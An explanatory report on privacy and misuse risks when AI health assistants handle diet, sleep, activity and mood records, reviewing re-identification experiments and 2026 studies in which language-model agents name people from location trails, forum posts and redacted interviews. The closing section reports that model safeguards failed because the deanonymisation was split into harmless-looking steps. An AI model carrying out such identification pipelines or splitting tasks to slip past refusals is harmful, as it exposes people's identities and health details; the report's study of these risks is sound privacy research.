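# Privacy and misuse risks when AI health assistants analyse diet, sleep, activity and mood records

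## What AI health assistants collect and where the records go

An AI health assistant is a chatbot or agent that answers questions using a person's own health and lifestyle data. If someone asks why they slept badly last week or what to eat before a long run, the assistant looks up their sleep, meals and workouts before it replies. It uses a lifestyle record, which is a dated series of one person's diet, sleep, activity, body-signal or mood entries, often going back years. Companies usually store these records under an account number or another code. How much the code protects a person depends on whether an outsider can trace the record to them by name, what the entries reveal about their health, and who else can access the entries.

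### The products of 2026

Most of these products are less than a year old. In *The health AI agent rush*, the legal scholar Christakis counted five launches in under three months. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Amazon released Health AI on 22 January, at first only to members of its One Medical clinics. Microsoft launched Copilot Health on 12 March, and Perplexity Health followed on 19 March. All five connect a chatbot to medical records and to wearables or wellness apps.

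Makers of phones and wearables have built their own health assistants. Samsung released a chatbot called Health Assistant in July, in beta for some US users (Holt, *Samsung aims to help you make more sense of health data*, 2026). Google has a Health Coach, and Oura, which makes a sensor ring, has an AI adviser. Apple's version, a redesigned Health app announced in September, is less of a chatbot. It applies Apple's AI models to sleep, activity, mental wellbeing, nutrition, lab results and data from other companies' apps, and produces daily summaries and recommendations (Apple, 2026). Apple pulled the redesign from a test release in October without explanation and restored it on 3 November, according to Mangalam (*Apple’s redesigned Health app returns in iOS 27.3 beta*, 2026).

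More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), when it opened the feature to US adults in July. The January figure was 230 million. Both figures include people who have not connected a health record, so the number who have must be much smaller. OpenAI also found that early testers had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated health area, so it changed the design. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation if the user allows it.

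### Why people connect their data

Part of the appeal of AI health assistants is the convenience of combining records kept in different places, such as test results in one hospital's portal, prescriptions in another and sleep data in a ring's app. One of OpenAI's early testers, a technical program manager with several overlapping conditions, used ChatGPT to turn diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes into a timeline, and then into summaries for a physical therapist or trainer.

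Many people find data from wearables confusing, and an AI assistant that can explain it at any hour fills a gap. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) cites a UK poll of 2,000 adults, about half of whom wore a tracking device. About 60% of respondents had at some point looked at their data and not understood it. More than 60% had searched online for answers, and only 28% had asked a medical professional.

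Safety also matters, because advice that ignores a person's history can do harm. Christakis points to research on the design of personal health agents that treats access to medical history as a clinical safety requirement for this reason. A standard meal plan with wholemeal bread is bad advice for someone with coeliac disease, and standard heart-rate targets for exercise are unsuitable for someone on beta blockers, which slow the heart. An assistant with the full record might catch both problems.

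Doctors seem to accept the argument up to a point. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, which Christakis also cites, 68% of US physicians were comfortable with patients using AI for medication questions and 64% for general health queries, but nearly half opposed its use to interpret pathology or radiology results. Clinicians may also take lifestyle data less seriously than patients hope. Boxall showed readings from his own devices to doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month of appointments, and all of them dismissed the devices as unreliable, though he concedes that this evidence is anecdotal.

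### One week of user 48213

The week of records below is invented, but trackers and food-logging apps collect every type of data in it. Mood runs from 1 (very low) to 5 (very good).

| Day | Bedtime | Steps | Meals logged | Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 22:50 | 8,900 | gluten-free oats; rice and lentils; omelette | 56 | 4 |
| Tue | 22:45 | 9,300 | gluten-free oats; baked potato; chicken and rice | 56 | 4 |
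| Wed | 08:20 (Thu) | 15,100 | rice salad; banana; gluten-free toast | 61 | 3 |
| Thu | 08:35 (Fri) | 14,700 | lentil soup; crisps; gluten-free toast | 63 | 2 |
| Fri | 23:40 | 5,200 | corn tacos | 62 | 2 |
| Sat | 21:30 | 4,100 | eggs; rice pasta; rice pasta | 58 | 3 |
| Sun | 22:10 | 31,400 | banana; rice cakes; steak and potatoes | 57 | 5 |

Apple's newest watches measure heart rate every five seconds, which adds up to 17,280 readings a day and more than six million a year for someone who never takes the watch off. They also measure heart rate variability, the variation in the gaps between beats, as often as every five minutes. This is a rough indicator of stress and recovery.

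### The path of a single row

Suppose that user 48213 wears an Oura ring, logs food in MyFitnessPal and carries an iPhone, and take the row for Thursday.

A smart ring senses pulse and movement, and its app uses them to work out bedtime and resting heart rate. The user types in meals. Each company stores the data it collects in its own database under its own privacy policy, and staff and contractors with the right permissions can generally read it. The company typically labels each user's records with a code, such as 48213, and keeps a separate table that links the code to an email address.

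The phone's health store then gathers data from many apps in one place. On an iPhone this is Apple Health, and on Android it is Health Connect. The user has to switch on sharing in each app. Oura users do this by opening the app's settings, choosing Apple Health and turning on the connection, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Some of an app's own scores may not transfer. Users can also log mood directly in Apple Health, which offers standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety.

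Apple's *Health App & Privacy* describes the settings that determine who can read a health record stored on an iPhone. The data is encrypted while the phone is locked. Apple cannot read the copy synced to iCloud if the user has turned on two-factor authentication. Apps can read the categories of data the user has allowed them to read. A relative or friend whom the user invites can see a summary that includes future updates and some past data. If the user shares data with a hospital, any provider there with access to the user's chart can see it.

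Medical records reach AI health assistants differently, through an intermediary. b.well (2026), a health-data company, announced in January that it supplies the link between ChatGPT and US healthcare providers. Other assistants rely on firms such as HealthEx or Terra API, and Christakis considers each firm another point of vulnerability. Thursday's row can reach ChatGPT without such a firm, because the iPhone app can read Apple Health once the user has chosen which categories to share.

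OpenAI now holds a synced copy. When the user asks ChatGPT "why do I feel so flat?", the software picks out entries that look relevant and adds them, along with the question, to the prompt (the text the model receives). At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission each time by default. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins (ChatGPT's links to other services), which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". ChatGPT can also bring up health data unasked, for example when it detects a new trend.

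OpenAI encrypts the data in storage and in transit but can still read it. Christakis found that none of the five products he compared used encryption strong enough to prevent the provider from reading health conversations. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company may also disclose data to vendors for hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, to authorities where the law requires it, and to other parties in a business transaction.

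The reply might mention a resting heart rate of 63 and two mornings when the user went to bed after eight, which puts those facts in the chat log as well. If the user later disconnects Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any of it repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. OpenAI does not train its main models on the synced data, but it may train on conversations that refer to it, depending on the user's settings.

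An assistant may also keep a copy in its memory, the notes it saves from past conversations and uses in later ones. OpenAI does not create memories directly from synced data, but it does create them from conversations about that data. If the user tells ChatGPT that night shifts on the ward are wearing them down, it may save this and use it weeks later in a chat about a job application. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described an original design that prevented this by keeping health memories in a separate space. Users who want that separation now have to set up a project with its own memory, turn memory off or use a temporary chat.

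Finally, records can go to connected apps. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Before such an action, ChatGPT runs extra checks that the sharing matches the request, and it may ask the user to confirm. The running partner and the company that carries the message then both have the information. In January OpenAI also listed Instacart among its health apps, for turning meal plans into shopping lists. A shopping list for user 48213 would show a grocery company a week of gluten-free food.

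Agents that act on their own add steps to this last stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe its dots as always-on agents. Each dot has a cloud computer and uses whatever apps the user connects. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave dots access to connected health data in November so that they can send reminders and suggestions. Users can also exchange texts with a dot, and those texts pass through Linq, an outside messaging firm. A text about a user's sleep could therefore go through a company the user has never heard of.

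### What the code hides

Only some of these copies are pseudonymised, which means they have codes in place of names but someone can still link the codes to people. The ring's maker can link them using its table of email addresses. OpenAI can identify the user more directly, because its copy belongs to an account with an email address and perhaps a payment card.

De-identification means removing listed identifiers, such as name and address, from a record. The law has its own definitions, which differ between countries. The table for the week above contains no name or address, so de-identification leaves all seven rows unchanged.

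Anonymisation means changing the data so that no one can reasonably link it to a person. An average resting heart rate for ten thousand night workers would probably qualify, but seven days of one person's bedtimes and meals might not. An assistant can't work from averages, because users want to know about their own records. Anonymisation can therefore protect copies that a company makes for research or statistics, but not the copy that the assistant reads.

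The unnamed week is risky because it contains quasi-identifiers, details that identify no one alone but narrow the candidates when combined with others. Two bedtimes after eight in the morning suggest night shifts on Wednesday and Thursday, and the 31,400 steps on Sunday suggest a long race. If a half marathon took place nearby that day, the organisers may well have published the runners' names, and anyone who also has a hospital's rota could cut that list down to a few people. Re-identification means establishing who a pseudonymised or de-identified record belongs to, and a linkage attack does this by matching the unnamed record to a named one. A week of desk work and early nights would be harder to re-identify because it would offer much less to match on.

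The same rows also allow sensitive inference, which means deriving a condition or trait the person did not disclose. User 48213 never logged a diagnosis, but a week of meals without wheat suggests coeliac disease or simply a preference for gluten-free food. The heart rate is harder to interpret, because a rise from 56 to 63 with a fall in mood could reflect night work, an infection, alcohol, early pregnancy or the start of a depressive episode. Acting on a wrong inference can do as much damage as acting on a correct one.

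### Four ways harm can arise

Someone may work out whose record it is or infer a condition from it, the record may leak, or a party with lawful access may use it for another purpose. These risks call for different protections. Encryption can stop a thief from reading the record, but a company that holds the key can still read it. Deleting names hardly prevents a spouse from recognising whose record it is, though it does help against strangers.

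Unnamed records are easiest to identify for people who already know something about the user. An employer that receives unnamed data from a workplace fitness scheme could use its staff rota to work out which employee a record belongs to. A former partner could recognise a race the user ran. Police might start with a time and place and ask whose tracker was moving there.

Some companies can use inferences from health records without knowing the person's name. An advertiser only has to show the right product to whoever is holding the phone, and an advertisement for pregnancy tests can reveal that the person may be pregnant to anyone looking over their shoulder. A life insurer would want a name because it has to decide about a particular applicant, and it might treat the heart rate and mood scores as signs of risk.

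Thieves can use health details for fraud or blackmail, and AI health assistants store many of these details in a few places. Christakis warns that a breach at one global provider could affect users in dozens of countries at once, whereas a hospital breach stays local. Smaller leaks can happen when a partner who knows the phone's passcode opens the health app, or when an assistant includes a health detail in a message to the wrong person.

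Companies can use health records for another purpose without any break-in. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover these consumer products, and Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that "ChatGPT is only bound by its own disclosures and promises". OpenAI promises not to sell personal data or use synced health data to target advertisements. All five companies promised at launch not to train foundation models on health data, but Christakis notes that this promise still allows product analytics and quality improvement. He adds that Amazon openly describes training on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information".

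Companies can make money by stretching such promises. Amazon can steer users towards its own clinics and pharmacy, and OpenAI has begun to earn money from advertising. After the January launch, Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* carried a warning that, for this reason, the barrier between health data and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight". Six months later, OpenAI let memories from health conversations carry over into ordinary chats.

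## Experiments that match unnamed activity and body-signal records to people

An employer that runs a fitness scheme may hold months of step data under its employees' names. If it also obtains a research file with the same kind of data, plus diagnoses, but no names, it could learn employees' diagnoses by matching the unnamed records to its own. Researchers have tested how often such matching succeeds, mostly with data from movement sensors and heart recordings. Success rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, and depend mostly on the number of candidates, whether both records cover the same days, and what else the attacker knows about each person.

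### How a linkage attack works

Two records of one person rarely match line by line, because a person's step count varies from day to day. The attacker therefore turns each record into features, which are numbers that stay fairly stable for one person and differ between people. For user 48213, these might be the usual bedtime, the share of steps taken before noon and the average resting heart rate. Software then compares the features of the unnamed record with those of every named record and picks the closest match.

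Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, ran a simple matching test on logs of app openings from one sec, an iPhone app that people install to spend less time on distracting apps. The researchers split each person's log into an earlier and a later half and turned each half into a list of numbers, such as the share of openings in each 45-minute slot of the week. They compared every pair of lists by cosine similarity, which measures how alike two patterns are regardless of their overall size. In groups of 243 to 1,467 people, a person's own later half ranked as the closest match to their earlier half 15–22% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% by guessing. Matching on timing alone, without the names of the apps, also beat chance. One author's institution had earlier decided that part of this data needed no formal ethics vote, because it was neither sensitive nor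 "suitable for identifying individuals".

Other experiments train a classifier, a model that learns to recognise each named person and then assigns one of those names to an unnamed record. With either method, the simplest attack always names someone, even if the right person is not on the list. A more careful attacker sets a minimum similarity and treats anything below it as no match.

### How much information a match needs

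Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits. It takes about 12 bits for a company with 5,000 employees and 33 for the whole world. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a retrospective by researchers who had re-identified people in a set of Netflix film ratings, cites the 33-bit figure to explain why detailed records are hard to anonymise.

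Suppose that one employee in 50 goes to bed after eight in the morning and that one in 500 ran a particular half marathon. The bedtime provides log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of information and the race provides 9. The total of 14.6 bits is more than the 12 or so an attacker needs to single out one of 5,000 employees. The bits can be added only if the details are independent. Night work also changes when a person eats and walks, so an attacker who already knows the bedtime learns little more from a meal at three in the morning.

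Matching a record to the right person gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because more strangers' records will resemble the target's by chance. Suppose one in every thousand strangers' records is similar enough to be mistaken for the target's. Among 100 strangers, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false match. Among 5,000, at least one is almost certain, and the attacker should expect about five in addition to the correct match.

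*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works out how large a population can get before this happens. Take a profile of k yes-or-no attributes, each of which a random person matches with probability p. A stranger then matches λ = kp of them on average. If the system flags anyone who matches at least c times that average, false alerts become likely at a population of roughly

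n ≈ √λ · e^(λ(c ln c − c + 1))

With 100 attributes, a 10% chance of matching each, and a threshold of 20 matches, the formula gives about 150 people. With 200 attributes and a threshold of 40, it gives about 10,000. Doubling the information lets the attacker search a population nearly seventy times larger. A record covering years is therefore riskier than one covering a week, although the attacker gains less in practice because a person's habits repeat.

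Exact copies are much easier to match than records that are only similar. The maker of a ring, the phone's health store and an AI health assistant can all hold the same daily step count for the same user. If that count can fall almost anywhere in a range of 10,000, the exact figure carries about 13 bits of information, and three days of exact figures carry about 40. In principle, that is enough to single out anyone on Earth. Someone who posts screenshots of three daily step counts under their own name has therefore published enough to link their name to every unnamed copy of the record. Rounding to the nearest hundred, as in the table for user 48213, cuts the information to about 7 bits a day.

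In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four known location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound was much weaker, at 22% for four points, but it rose to 87% for five. A lifestyle record that includes running routes also carries this risk. Most of the experiments on activity and body signals left out location and addressed the harder question of whether a person's data from one period resembles their data from another closely enough to identify them.

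### A week of movement from 14,451 people

In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) considered the case of an employer with a wellness programme. They used data from the 2003–2004 and 2005–2006 rounds of NHANES, a large US health survey. For seven days, participants wore a sensor on the right hip that recorded how intensely they moved each minute. The researchers added these readings up into 20-minute blocks and excluded weekend data.

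The researchers trained models on movement data from Monday to Wednesday, then removed the record numbers from the Thursday and Friday data and tested whether the models could match each person's data to the right number. The record numbers stood in for names, since the matching problem is the same. Both sets of data also included each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of these details, so the movement data was only needed to tell apart people who shared all six.

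The table gives the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 round. The results that involve activity come from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| What the attacker knows | Adults correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Six demographic details and activity in 20-minute blocks | 94.9% |
| Six demographic details and daily activity totals | 87.0% |
| Six demographic details alone | 81.2% |
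| Age, sex and activity in 20-minute blocks | 32.0% |
| Activity in 20-minute blocks alone | 5.9% |
| Daily activity totals alone | 0.2% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.02% |

The 81.2% is the paper's own figure, although the count it gives, 3,880 of 4,720, works out at 82.2%.

In their summary, Na and colleagues report that machine learning re-identified the activity data of about 95% of adults. This overstates what activity contributes, because four in five adults could be matched without it. Adding movement data matched about 600 more people. The test also made demographic details unusually useful for matching. The records for both halves of the week used answers from the same interview, so they agreed perfectly, whereas an employer and a hospital might have different household incomes for the same person. A national sample is also more varied than the staff of one company, many of whom have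 similar ages, incomes and education.

Activity records carry information about identity, since a match rate of 5.9% is about 280 times what guessing would achieve. The 32% figure is probably the most relevant to AI health assistants, because fitness apps usually ask for age and sex but not for income or country of birth. Age in whole years and sex would split 4,720 adults into about 136 groups of around 35 people. Picking at random within the right group would succeed about 3% of the time, so movement data raised the success rate roughly tenfold.

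When records were matched on activity alone, moving from 20-minute blocks to daily totals cut the match rate from 5.9% to 0.2%. Daily totals combined with demographics still gave a match rate of 87.0%, and the researchers also concluded from this that adding activity up over longer periods does little to protect people. But most of that 87.0% comes from the demographics, so coarser data seems to help a good deal if the demographic details are also removed. The paper recommends combining the data of many people.

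The pattern was similar for the 2,427 children in the same round. The model matched 87.4% of them using all the data and 10.5% using activity alone. Using demographics alone, it matched 61.6%, a lower share than for adults, presumably because children differ little in education. The adult results stayed between 92.8% and 94.9% whichever weekdays were used for training and testing.

In the main experiment, everyone in the test half was also in the training half, which a real attacker could not count on. Na and colleagues therefore also ran a version where a fifth of the people appeared only in the training data and another fifth only in the test data. The success rate was 90.5%, counting a correct "no match" as a success, and they expect it to drop substantially with less overlap. Because every record was in local time, they also suspected that the model relied on daily rhythms and that putting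 all records on one clock might weaken it. But a common clock might instead make matching easier, because it can reveal roughly where someone lives. In the app-opening logs, one group of users came from around the world with all times on a single clock, and when Schmitt and colleagues sorted those users by weekly pattern, the clusters probably reflected time zones.

Both halves of the 2018 data came from the same week, so the experiment could not show whether a person's movements would still identify them six months later.

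### Seconds of signal, but small groups

Sensors that record many times a second capture much finer detail than a 20-minute total. *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies…* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that recognised people from such recordings of brain waves, movement, the heart's electrical activity and other signals. Of the 57 studies that reported the share of people correctly identified, 53 put it between 86% and 100%.

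Some experiments identified people from less than a minute of data. Thirty seconds of wrist movement while typing was enough to identify people in a group of 34 with 99.2% accuracy. In a group of 51, 50 seconds of smartwatch data recorded during toothbrushing gave 96% accuracy. Ten heartbeats gave about 96% accuracy for 33 people who wore sensor clothing in daily life over six weeks. In a study of five firefighters, a single heartbeat was nearly always enough, even when six months separated it from the training data.

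However, all but four of the 72 studies had fewer than 100 people, and the largest had 421. Identifying one person among 34 takes about 5 bits of information, compared with about 12 for one person in a company of 5,000. Chikwetu and colleagues note that the four larger studies did about as well as the small ones, but leave open whether the results would hold in larger populations. They included only studies that demonstrated identification or authentication, which favoured successful results. Many of the methods come from research on logging in by heartbeat or gait, where a cooperative user wears the same device in the same way each time.

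Chikwetu and colleagues insist that linking two unnamed records does not reveal who someone is, and that the attacker must also hold data with names. Their example is an employee who has HIV, has not told their employer, and takes part in a stroke study that shares its sensor data without names but with health details. The employer finds out only if it also has sensor data from that employee and can match the two.

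In *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI research*, Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) use the term "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where software recognises a pattern as unique to one person without identifying that person. They consider the chance of an outsider then linking the pattern to a name minimal, because normally only the lead researchers hold the list of names. That is reasonable for clinical studies but less so for consumer records, because wearable makers, app companies and workplace schemes routinely hold signals and names together. An attacker without a named dataset may also be able to use an AI agent to search the web for the person.

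### From a hundred people to thirteen thousand

*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers wanted to know whether each person has a distinctive walk, since a change in it might be an early sign of disease or of a risk of falling. They used later rounds of the same US survey, in which people wore a wrist sensor that took 80 readings a second for up to a week. Nobody had labelled when the wearers were walking, so the researchers first used software to find the steps.

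For each second of walking, the researchers paired the acceleration at each moment with the acceleration a fraction of a second earlier and counted how often each pair of values occurred, which produced a kind of image of the person's stride. They built a model for each person from the images for 2 minutes 15 seconds of walking and tested it on another 45 seconds. In one version, they mixed all the seconds before splitting them into training and test data, so both sets could include data from the same walk. In the other, the test data came from a later day than the training data.

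The table shows how well their basic model performed as the number of candidates grew. It gives the median where the researchers tested several groups of the same size.

| Candidates | Mixed days: ranked first | Mixed days: in top 1% | Later day: ranked first | Later day: in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 78% | 28% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 76% | 15% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 75% | 11% | 28% |
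| 5,000 | 15% | 69% | 2.1% | 26% |
| 13,367 (mixed) or 10,770 (later day) | 9.7% | 68% | 0.03% | 26% |

The model had a 78% success rate when tested on 100 people with the days mixed. With the full sample and a later day, the same model matched only about 3 of 10,770 people. Refinements helped, but mostly with mixed days. Giving the model extra copies of the target's data raised the mixed-day success rate from 9.7% to 41%. The best result across days was 5.2%, which is still about 560 people correctly identified.

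Mood, tiredness and how the device sits on the wrist change from one day's walk to the next, which makes people harder to match across days. More data partly makes up for this. With 30 minutes of walking per person instead of three, the basic model matched 59% of people across days in groups of 100, and 27% in a group of 1,541. Koffman and colleagues had only a week of data, so an attacker with months of someone's data might do better.

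The rates in the top 1% columns hardly change as the group grows, and they may matter more to a determined attacker than the rate of first-place matches. In the later-day test, the top 1% of 10,770 people is a shortlist of about 108, which contained the right person about a quarter of the time. If the attacker also knows the person's age and sex, only one or two people on that list may fit. Movement data that cannot identify anyone by itself can identify someone when combined with other details, much as it did in the 2018 experiment.

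These results come from raw sensor readings. An AI health assistant that reads a phone's health store normally gets step counts and workout summaries, which don't record the shape of a stride. The risk from raw readings applies mainly to the device maker's database and to research datasets.

In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) propose a model with two adjustable parameters that uses the results of small experiments to forecast what fraction of people a technique would correctly identify in a large population. They offer it as an explanation of why identification systems do well in laboratory tests and then fail in practice. Such a forecast would be more informative than a success rate from 34 typists, but it would still inherit the flaws of the small experiment. For example, a test with mixed days would give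 too high a forecast for an attack months later.

How quickly accuracy falls as the number of people grows also depends on the data. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) reported that an attack on location and grocery-shopping records lost accuracy only slowly as more people were included. Shops and products are distinct items, so a person who buys the same unusual combination every week stands out even among many people. Strides vary along a continuous scale, and each person added to the sample is likely to walk a little like somebody already in it.

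### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity, and some smartwatches can record a short one. Its shape depends partly on the heart's anatomy, which makes it more distinctive to a person than a pulse rate. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who holds ECGs from some named people could find them in an unnamed collection without knowing in advance who is in it. The researchers combined five public datasets, most of them recordings of heart patients. The paper reports a total of 109 people, but the datasets it lists add up to 106.

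Their model first finds the named person whose heart signal most closely matches the unnamed one, then rejects the match if its confidence is too low. The headline accuracy was 85%, but accuracy was 74% in the scenario the researchers describe as realistic, where the attacker has only partial knowledge.

False matches to strangers matter more in practice. At the best threshold, the model wrongly matched 15.6% of people who were not in the attacker's files and missed 12.8% of those who were. If an attacker had named ECGs for 50 people and searched an unnamed collection of 5,000 people that included all of them, these rates would produce at most 44 correct matches and about 770 false ones. Roughly 19 of every 20 matches would be wrong. Such matches would be little use to a blackmailer who needs certainty, but they could hurt a stranger if an insurer or employer acted on one.

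The experiment was also easier than a real attack because the attacker's samples came from the same datasets as the targets, and apparently from other parts of the same recordings. The walking study shows how much this can inflate results. The five datasets also used different equipment, so the model may have learned to recognise differences between recorders as well as between heartbeats. The firefighter study suggests that a heartbeat can stay recognisable for six months, but it had only five people.

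### Models that reveal whose data trained them

Companies and researchers also train models on body signals, and these models can leak information about the people whose data they were trained on. Developers train a wearable foundation model on unlabelled device data from many people, then adapt it to many prediction tasks. The model compresses each stretch of data into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's signal feeds it to the model and tries to tell from the output whether that person's data was in the training set.

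The fact that someone's data was used to train a model can itself be sensitive. One of the datasets in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) consists entirely of patients with congestive heart failure. Anyone who learns that a person's data from that dataset was used in training also learns the person's diagnosis.

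The researchers trained four types of ECG model on each of five datasets and attacked them in several ways. The attacker with the least access saw only a score, such as how accurately the model filled in a hidden piece of the signal, which is usually more accurate for "members", the people whose records were used in training. An attacker with more access saw the embeddings and checked how close the target's were to those of known members. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

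With access to embeddings, the attack reached a perfect 1.0 against the two models trained by comparing altered copies of the same signal, on both the heart failure dataset and a set of long recordings from wearable sensors. On the largest dataset, it reached 0.68 and 0.69 against the same models. At a setting meant to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, it identified just over a quarter of the members there. With only a single score, the attack still reached 0.94 against one of the other models on the wearable recordings, so hiding the embeddings did not always help.

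The perfect scores warrant considerable caution. Those two datasets have 15 people each, and the researchers had to split them, along with a similar number of outsiders, into groups for training, calibrating and testing the attack, so a perfect score reflects only a handful of correct calls. The outsiders also came from other datasets, with different equipment and sampling rates, so the attack may have detected the recording equipment rather than the person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that revealing which hospital or study a signal came from is also a privacy risk.

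They also conclude that small groups leak most, but their results support this only loosely. The smallest dataset, with seven people, gave at most 0.75. If size matters, a commercial model trained on millions of wearers should leak far less about each person than a hospital model trained on 15 patients. The attack is also of limited use against an ordinary wearer of a popular device, because learning that their data helped train the maker's model reveals little more than that they own the device.

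### Sleep, food and mood logs

None of these experiments tried to match a sleep diary, food log or set of mood scores to a person. Chikwetu and colleagues' review of 72 studies would probably have missed such work because they searched for the names of sensors. Evidence on these records has to come from related data.

Of the records these experiments did not test directly, sleep records are the most similar to the data they used. App openings stop when people go to bed and resume when they get up, so the timing patterns that Schmitt and colleagues matched across two periods partly reflect sleep. Participants in the 2018 experiment took the sensor off at night, so their 20-minute blocks also showed roughly when each day began and ended. Bedtimes probably carry some identifying information, but neither study measured how much they contributed to its matching accuracy.

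The evidence on food comes from the attack on grocery records and from glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear and whose readings rise after many meals. Hallaj and colleagues cite a 2021 study that matched glucose records to the right wearer with 86.8% accuracy. Both kinds of record are indirect measures of what one person eats, because glucose also depends on the body and on insulin, and groceries may feed a whole family. A typed food log could be more identifying than either, because it records one person's meals in that person's own words.

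Mood scores are probably the hardest to match by resemblance. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.3 bits, and most people use only two or three of the values. Mood also changes for reasons that do not repeat from one month to the next, so last spring's scores may be little help in recognising this autumn's. An exact copy is easier to match, because thirty days of scores could carry up to 70 bits. If a therapist's app held those scores under the user's name, that would be enough to identify the unnamed version.

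## Experiments in which language-model agents identify people

An attacker who has only a series of step counts needs a second copy of them, already linked to a name, to identify the person. A food diary may need no second copy if one entry reads "cake at Priya's leaving do, then the night bus home from St Luke's". That entry contains a name, an event and a workplace, and public web pages may mention all three. Checking those pages used to take a person hours, but a language-model agent can do this kind of work in minutes for a few dollars. Such an agent is a language model that can run searches, open web pages and decide what to do next from what it finds.

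In 2026, several research groups measured how well language-model agents identify people from location trails, interviews, forum posts and small tables of data. None of the groups gave an agent records of diet, sleep, activity or mood, so the results apply only partly to such records.

### What an agent adds

Older linkage attacks needed data in matching columns, such as film titles and star ratings. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works on ordinary writing. A model reads a person's posts and lists details such as their job, city and interests. Software uses the list to find similar candidate profiles, and a model then compares the best few and picks one or none. The attacker ranks the matches by confidence and discards the weak ones.

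The researchers tried this on LinkedIn profiles and accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method linked 45.1% of people to their accounts. An adapted version of the Netflix attack linked 0.1%. Success fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, whereas accuracy in the walking experiment fell much faster. With the threshold set so that 90% of matches were correct, the method found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000.

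In another test, an agent with web access received summaries of 338 Hacker News users, without names or links, and had to work out who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

### From a location trail to a name

Data brokers sell phone location histories without the owners' names. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether agents could supply the names. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the attempt, and simulated three weeks of location points around each person's real home and any workplace. They added invented leisure stops to make the task harder.

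A chain of agents estimated where the phone's owner lived and worked, looked for the addresses, and then searched public registers and websites for a person who matched both. The system stopped whenever the evidence was too weak, for example if the home was in a large block of flats. It did not contact anyone or use fake accounts.

The agents produced 19 names, of which 18 were correct, identifying 42% of the 43 participants. The researchers had also searched the web themselves and judged that 25 participants could be identified unambiguously. The agents named 18 of those 25 (72%). For two of the seven they missed, they found the right household, which revealed at least the surname. For two others, they found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. The one wrong name came from a false match between a candidate and a home address.

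Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name. At the same rate, someone with 5,000 unnamed trails could try them all for about $11,200. The agents can work in parallel, so time would not be much of an obstacle either.

The participants were fairly easy to find. Company websites listed 33 of the 43 by name, and a public residential register listed 19. The agents also used Switzerland's federal register of buildings to find out how many dwellings an address contained. Success could be lower in a country without such a register. The researchers ran each case only once and did not test a human investigator for comparison. They do cite a 2007 study that identified about 5% of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data, but those traces were real and probably messier than the simulated ones.

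### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for the publications. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

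The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li checked them by hand and rejected one because its main project still seemed to be under review. The remaining six were a quarter of the interviews Li attempted but only 5% of the scientists. A matched paper does not always identify the speaker, since most papers have several authors, although some of the matches were theses with only one.

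Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li found that the models' own safeguards did not prevent the attack either, because each step looked harmless when requested separately.

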